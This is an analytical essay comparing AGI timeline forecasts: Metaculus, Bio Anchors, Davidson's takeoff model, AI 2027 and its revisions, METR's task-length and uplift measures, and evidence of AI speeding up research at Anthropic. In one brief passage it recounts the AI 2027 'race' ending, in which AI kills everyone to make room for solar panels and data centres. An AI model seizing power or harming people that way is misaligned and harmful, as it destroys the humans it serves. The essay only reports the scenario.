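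Real surprises could produce the same fall, and AI has kept surprising forecasters since then, as Todd's comparison showed. One good way to separate the two explanations is to check whether the next revision was predictable. A reader who extended the falling Metaculus line in February 2025 would have been wrong for the rest of that year.

FutureSearch followed named forecasters and found that they tended to revise their AGI dates in the same direction around the same time. During 2025, only Todd moved to an earlier date, while several others moved later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. At the end of the post, its author half-admits to knowing the direction of the next update, which under the post's own rule is a reason to update immediately.

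Because forecasters read the same news and one another's posts, a dozen matching revisions may amount to one piece of evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. Agreement across methods does strengthen the case, but survey respondents, platform forecasters and modelers were all responding to the same few language models.

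The Metaculus median can also move when nobody changes their mind, because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, a change in an aggregate may come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. The easier question grew from about 20 forecasters to 747 by spring 2023. The harder one gained 242 between February and August 2025, according to Metaculus, while its median date shifted later by more than two years. FutureSearch's named forecasters also moved their dates later that year, so newcomers probably don't explain the whole shift.

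The fact that forecasters have repeatedly moved the date earlier doesn't show that the current date is still too late. If they have caught up with the evidence, subtracting another three years to allow for their past slowness would create a new error. They may even have overcorrected, which would make the current date too early.

### Why a good short-range record is not enough

Metaculus and Samotsvety earned their reputations on questions that resolve quickly. Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time in September 2026, is a seasonal contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary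 forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but a fifteen-year forecast covers a period about 18 times as long as 300 days.

Short-term questions also tend to have precedents. Someone forecasting whether a state will restrict data centres by September can look at how similar bills have fared. AGI has no close precedents, and its arrival would settle only one question. Metaculus opened in 2015, so no fifteen-year forecast made there has reached its end date, and its harder AGI question is not scheduled to close until December 2199.

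Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, lists among the things researchers still need to learn how forecasting success declines on less traditional questions. It is about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but the same evidence is missing for people. A government has better reason to trust Metaculus and similar platforms on whether a licensing bill will pass by next summer than on whether the licences will be needed by 2041.

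## Biological Anchors: a date computed from computing power

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, who can enter a date without giving a reason, someone who builds a quantitative model has to list its inputs. If the model's date looks wrong, we can search for the input responsible.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation, which probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, asked Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050.

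The model compares two amounts of computation in each future year:

chance that someone can train transformative AI in year Y = chance that the computation required in Y is less than the computation someone would pay for in Y

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra counted computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra's main estimate for transformative AI starts from the human brain:

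1. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁵.
2. Engineers usually build less efficient machines than evolution does, so Cotra guessed that an AI would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.
3. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. Trends in language models suggest that it would need about 10¹³ pieces of training data.
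5. For each piece, the network has to work for a while before it learns how well it did. Cotra called this the effective horizon, but "feedback interval" is less easy to confuse with other horizons. It is about one second for predicting the next word and could be years for a research project.

Cotra's central estimate was 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of feedback interval. The interval was the least certain input, so Cotra split it into three ranges and added three other biological reference points, or anchors.

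| Anchor | Assumption | Central estimates (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does in 32 years | 10²⁴, then adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Network, short interval | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³⁰–10³³ | 20% |
| Genome | The AI has as many parameters as the human genome has units of information | Slightly above the short interval | 10% |
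| Network, medium interval | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³³–10³⁶ | 30% |
| Network, long interval | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁶–10³⁹ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the cheapest workable route to transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The weights are judgements. For example, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because it implied that transformative AI was already affordable or nearly so, which seemed unlikely when neural networks had so few commercial uses.

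### One run of the model

Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years.

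Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which corresponds to a feedback interval of about three hours. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, it falls to 2.5 × 10³³ by 2025. The largest training run that year uses $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6 million times too little. Closing that gap takes 22.6 doublings. Each year hardware contributes 0.4 of a doubling, spending 0.5 and algorithms 0.4:

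22.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 17.4 years after the start of 2025, or 2042

Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| Requirement ten times smaller | 2039 |
| Requirement a thousand times smaller | 2034 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 8 months, from 2020 | 2032 |

So the rate of algorithmic progress can matter more than a thousandfold error about the brain. The run leaves out Cotra's limits on how far each trend could go. By 2032, the fastest algorithms would have slightly passed the highest of those limits.

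The full model repeats this calculation across all the anchors and their uncertainties, and gives a 50% chance that someone could afford the training run by 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 after judging that reasons for a later date, such as a shortage of training data, roughly balanced reasons for an earlier one, such as a cheaper method. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

### The 2022 revision

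In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), published about four months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved the median to about 2040, the earliest median that had seemed plausible two years before. Cotra also raised the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The new forecast implied roughly a 20% chance within five years and just over 50% within fifteen.

The most important reason was that Cotra no longer thought AI had to do almost everything a remote worker does. Cotra now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made short feedback intervals more plausible. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this makes the date in the run above about two and a half years earlier. Slow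 commercial use of language models was a reason for a later date.

The listed reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, although one commenter asked whether Cotra still assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year.

Much of the revision came from further thought, so part of it could have come earlier, as with Samotsvety's revision. Cotra also described social pressure against a big revision, because it would make the original report look less reasonable, and social pressure towards one, because most of Cotra's social circle expected AI soon.

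### What happened to the inputs

Nobody can check the 2050 date yet. Alexander calls it twenty years too late in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but he is comparing it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The forecast's inputs are a better test because Epoch AI has measured what happened to them.

Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, even though the model predates the boom in data centres. Cotra did not account for training runs getting longer, which added some computation. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by about 30% a year but which roughly tripled each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

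Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They found that the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, which means the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image test but not for a transformative AI that nobody had built. The argument was sensible, but the change moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A 16-month halving time would have given 2037 in the simplified run. Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for about half of the ten-year difference between 2042 and 2032, and the slow rate in the study accounts for the rest.

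Alexander attributes the slow rate to the choice of task, image classification, which had become easy. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

An error in a growth rate also compounds. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a model uses a factor of 1.3, its estimate of efficiency will be about 65 times too low after five years and 280,000 times too low after fifteen.

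Cotra had warned readers that she had spent least time on this input. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to that warning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Allowing for a wide range of rates would have raised that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outside teams test influential AI models in this way, as they do in climate science.

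### Does the brain tell us anything about dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that the computation in a brain doesn't help predict when engineers will build AI, because they may use computation quite differently from a brain. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

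Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already written on his blog, Cold Takes, that Bio Anchors puts rough bounds on when transformative AI will arrive rather than pinpointing the most likely year. It could come much sooner after a breakthrough, or much later if even huge amounts of trial and error can't teach AI some tasks. On this view, if companies will be able to afford brain-sized training runs by mid-century, anyone who expects transformative AI only in 2150 needs to explain why those runs would fail.

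The late bound still looks useful, but the early one looks much weaker. Cotra's earliest plausible median was 2040, and Metaculus forecasters now predict 2030 for their harder definition of AGI. A government can use a late bound to justify preparing at some point this century, but not to decide whether a licensing office has to open by 2030.

Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but argues that no new approach has displaced the one Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes that argument. Since 2024, AI has improved partly by doing more computation while it answers a question, which Cotra's model of training computation leaves out. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied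 that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so this was a one-off gain of about two years. Either way, the algorithmic error is large enough to explain most of the gap between Cotra's date and current ones without a new approach.

The two essays also disagree about the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which comes from the brains of nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, since a model based only on the human brain and a feedback interval of hours to days gives almost the same date. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* answers that an anchor based mostly on worms is a sign that the method no longer reflected reality, which casts doubt on the other anchors too. Alexander's argument supports the median date, but not the probabilities of a very early or very late arrival, which depend on the extreme anchors and matter a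 great deal to planners.

Later modellers stopped basing their estimates of required computation on the brain. Lifland and colleagues explain that the AI Futures Project estimates the computation required for an Automated Coder from METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete.

### Davidson's model of the gap

Bio Anchors assumes that only people do AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) instead models AI as gradually taking over research tasks, so that each generation helps develop the next. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

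Open Philanthropy, which published the full report, gives its central question as how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. Without help from AI:

gap in years = log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives a gap of ten years, and 12-fold growth gives a gap of 3.7 years. As AI helps with research, growth speeds up, which shortens the gap further. According to Alexander, adding this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

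In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) reran the model with two changes. The first raised annual growth from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, Epoch AI's figure. The second lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that AI in late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Version | AI able to automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
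| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

After allowing for a slowdown in spending and for faster and slower scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. Alexander credits that date to Epoch AI's measurements and concludes that Bio Anchors needed only one or two corrected inputs to look prescient. But the measurements alone give 2034. The shift from 2034 to 2030 depends on Crox's guess about what share of research AI could do in 2024, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data and could plausibly be from 1% to 10%.

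In Crox's rerun, AI barely changes the pace of progress until it can do more than 80% of research. Effective compute then grows about ten-billion-fold in the two years around full automation. In the central scenario, AI can automate 20% of research by the end of 2026 and all of it by the end of 2028. A government that began three years of preparation at the 20% mark would finish a year after full automation, when most of that growth had already happened. With Davidson's original settings, AI passes the 20% mark in 2036 and reaches full automation around 2040, so the same preparation would finish about a year before full automation.

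The gap could also be longer than the model implies. The model counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably automate it within a year, whether or not they do, and it assumes companies use each new AI as soon as they have trained it. Delays in adoption would weaken the feedback, as do bottlenecks elsewhere in research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because research also needs computation for experiments. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters put AI's contribution much higher.

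## AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, also used Cotra's figures for the cost of computing in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), but his forecast was very different because he wrote it as a story. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it would happen, described 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. The forecast spans the five-year horizon, and nearly all of that period has now passed.

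In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the post with Kokotajlo. Most of the verdicts below come from that interview.

| Year | What Kokotajlo expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
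| 2024 | Nobody trains much bigger models, and the chip shortage eases | Wrong on both |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and the internet splits into rival political territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Came in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
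| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work, with no visible effect on world economic growth | Right |

Kokotajlo's predictions of what companies would build with language models were mostly accurate. He says he asked what the obvious next use of the technology was, and admits he was lucky to get so many of the years right. His predictions about politics and chip factories were less accurate, and he was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. For example, he expected AI agents to come from training language models on games, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

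Kokotajlo greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, even though he thought that computing costs and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than Cotra expected. He estimated that better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given result tenfold between 2020 and 2025. At the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, the reduction was about 240-fold.

The people who graded Kokotajlo's post had reasons to be generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, but Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. Kokotajlo counts his doubts about self-driving cars as a success, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The post also gave few probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the whole story, and, like Legg's 2009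 forecast, it is famous partly because it turned out well. It is still good evidence that someone can describe AI products five years ahead. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI, because the story stopped before AGI arrived.

### The scenario and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) used the same method. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and each generation helps to build a better one until superintelligence arrives. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, as summarised by Antena 3 (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*), AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. Kokotajlo told Collier that the scenario covers fewer years than the 2021 post but more technological change, so it may be harder to get right.

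AI 2027 used that year because its authors considered it the most likely one for AGI, though their medians were later. The scenario's web page has carried a note saying so since November 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. FutureSearch, which helped write the forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to a Longterm Wiki copy of its later review.

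A scenario written one step at a time tends to underestimate how long events will take. Suppose the path to AGI has three steps, each most likely to take six months but averaging a year because some steps take much longer. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step will have AGI arrive after 18 months, although the average total is three years.

Outside readers disagreed about how accurate the scenario's first months were. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's August 2025 predictions had essentially come true by the end of September. The forum writer tdko looked at the numbers and was less impressed. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the software test SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, but the record then was about 75%, and AI had still not reached 85% by the end of the year.

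Kokotajlo and Lifland, grading their own scenario, estimated that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, an average of measures that varied widely. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted pace and later overtook the scenario. But AI's contribution to speeding up research, on which the whole scenario depends, was at only 17%. In August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

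### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The table gives the three main forecasters' median dates. The superhuman coder milestone used in April 2025 was slightly harder to reach than the Automated Coder milestone that replaced it. Halstead did not make a full forecast until August 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
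| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR (AI that replaces a lab's researchers) | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of its model in December 2025 put fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because the group had improved how it modelled AI's help with research rather than because of events.

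Press reports then confused the milestones. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a report for a Japanese technology site, used the model's May 2031 date for an Automated Coder as the date of AGI in its headline, although an AI that replaces programmers still can't do most other cognitive work. The article also attributed the delay to physical limits such as power shortages and slow data-centre construction, which were not the group's main explanation.

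In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for bringing their forecasts forward in April. New models were improving faster than expected on METR's tests, and coding agents were selling well. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that AI would have to manage before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On his estimate of the trend, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

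Suppose a government needs three years to set up a licensing office and wants it ready when an Automated Coder arrives. Under Lifland's median forecast from December 2025, it could wait until early 2029 to start. Under his median forecast from August 2026, it would have to start in January 2027. Under Kokotajlo's median forecast from the same month, it should have started in November 2024.

The forecasters also differed in how certain they were. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If no Automated Coder has arrived by the end of 2031, Kokotajlo's August forecast will have failed badly, but Lifland's will still look reasonable.

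### How METR measures task length

Until August 2026 the group's forecasts depended mainly on the METR time horizon. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and it devised the measure because AI soon masters any single benchmark, which makes a long-run trend impossible to draw. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks, from snippets of software work lasting a second to research problems that keep an expert busy for eight hours. The measurement works like this:

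1. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people.
2. An AI attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the METR time horizon.
5. METR plots the leading models' results against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

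The curve in step 3 has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the METR time horizon at 50% and b sets how quickly success falls. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, H was 4 hours 49 minutes, but at 80% success the figure was just 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give b ≈ 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. The curve behind AI 2027 had put the 80% figure at four hours by the end of 2025, about nine times the real one.

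The measure is how long the tasks take humans, so a 27-hour result doesn't mean the AI works for 27 hours. It mostly covers software tasks with clear answers. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

METR's original trend had a doubling time of seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written when METR updated its tasks early in 2026, had already noted the tenfold pace but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

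Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including METR's. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and two straight trends with a break between them fitted those three best. This supports a one-time jump to a faster pace more than the ever-faster growth in AI 2027, though the series are too short to rule out either.

### The arithmetic from 27 hours

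In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The time until they manage a longer task is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 27 hours)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
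| One working month | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Three working years | 28 months (spring 2029) | 55 months (mid-2031) |

On the faster trend, raising the target task length from a month to a year delays the forecast by 13 months. Keeping the one-month target but using the slower trend, whose doubling time is nearly twice as long, delays it by nine months. The choice of target can therefore matter more than the choice of trend, and nobody has measured the right target. In August, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, since replacing programmers involves more than finishing long tasks.

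The date also depends on the required success rate. At 80% success, METR's figure was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in early 2029, a few months later than the 50% figure does. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in October 2031, just before the end of the five-year horizon.

These calculations assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, AI reaches tasks a working year long in 17 months instead of 22; if each takes 10% more, AI gets there in 29 months. With shrinking doubling times, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 36 months, so at some point the measure stops meaning much. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only how doubling times shrink or grow can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

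### Estimating the speed-up directly

Because of these problems, in August the group gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extends the growth of (uplift − 1):

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

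The present uplift is the least reliable input, although it sounds like the easiest to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 put it at 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought that was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an Automated Coder in September 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 gives one in spring 2030. Planners would therefore face more than two years of uncertainty even if everyone agreed about the future trend.

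The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many benchmarks. The methods based on task length, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But each forecaster chose the settings for all three methods, and the group admits they may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift method before choosing his settings for it.

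### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

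METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the data included three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. Without the newest models, Anthropic's estimate had been 1.7. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

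METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the argument. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That implies:

AI-driven speed = 1 + 80% × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times normal

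Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6. The low end would not be surprising, because it falls within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to thezvi. The result is therefore a shock to the AI Futures Project's model only if METR's central estimate is roughly right.

METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal progress were a quarter faster than in that period, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. It saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had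 changed several times during the visit. The estimate could also be too low if AI starts to do research without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because METR can enter Anthropic only when the company allows it. Cotra, who now works at METR, also wants much more concrete evidence made public.

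Forecasters in an earlier pilot study partly anticipated this pattern. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if AI were beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert gave it a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster 18%. Both groups thought faster growth in computing power unlikely and expected the biggest gains to come from improving models after their initial training. They were right about computing power, if METR's account is correct, and a doubling is still well short of the threefold acceleration they thought improbable.

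### From a faster pace to a 2027 date

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into dates for SAR in several ways, using it along with other data from Anthropic.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
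| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving AI, by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their data. Most use Anthropic's figures, its employees' opinions or METR's reading of them, so an error about Anthropic would shift several rows together. Davidson's date also depends on the assumption that better software alone is enough to keep AI improving itself.

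The last method gives the earliest date and requires readers to take the most on trust. The group ran its August model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If something else caused the acceleration at Anthropic, these are the wrong runs to keep. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 gives a later date. The group looked for the reason its August forecast had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

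In April 2025, Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had. Three months later, he expected SAR, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. If that proves right, allowing for model error made his 2025 forecast worse.

thezvi accepted METR's findings but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates produce large differences in dates, so thezvi wants plans that can cope with a 2027 arrival and still have a fallback if the year passes without one.

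### What Google and OpenAI report

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

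Then in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have been less precise than the October report, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Google's index gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's doubling is happening across the industry. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR confidently ruled out only one of those inputs, faster growth in training computation.

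Naam's strongest evidence comes from real work. With 80% success, AI completed tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark estimates were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high.

Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people with general skill, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If that explained a factor of ten, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three, or roughly six months of progress on the fast trend. But Naam found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and a difference in whose time is measured can't explain that.

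A licensing stage that starts when AI can do a month of work with 80% reliability would begin in early 2028 on the fast trend and September 2029 on the slow one, based on METR's benchmark figure. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes instead moves those dates to July 2029 and March 2032, the second of which is outside the five-year horizon.

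## How often forecasts for other technologies slip

Few long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates, but many older predictions about other technologies can now be checked. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and technical experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Forecasts of transformative AI are about effects, so they may be less reliable than forecasts of the technology alone.

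### What RAND's experts expected

Forecasting became more systematic after the Second World War, when the American government wanted to identify technologies of military importance, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which made the Delphi method famous. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions without knowing who else is taking part. They then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again.

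Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the RAND forecasts. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1964 for 1984 could be up to six years off and still count. Eleven forecasts (18%) were hits. Mullins estimated that random guessing would score 21%.

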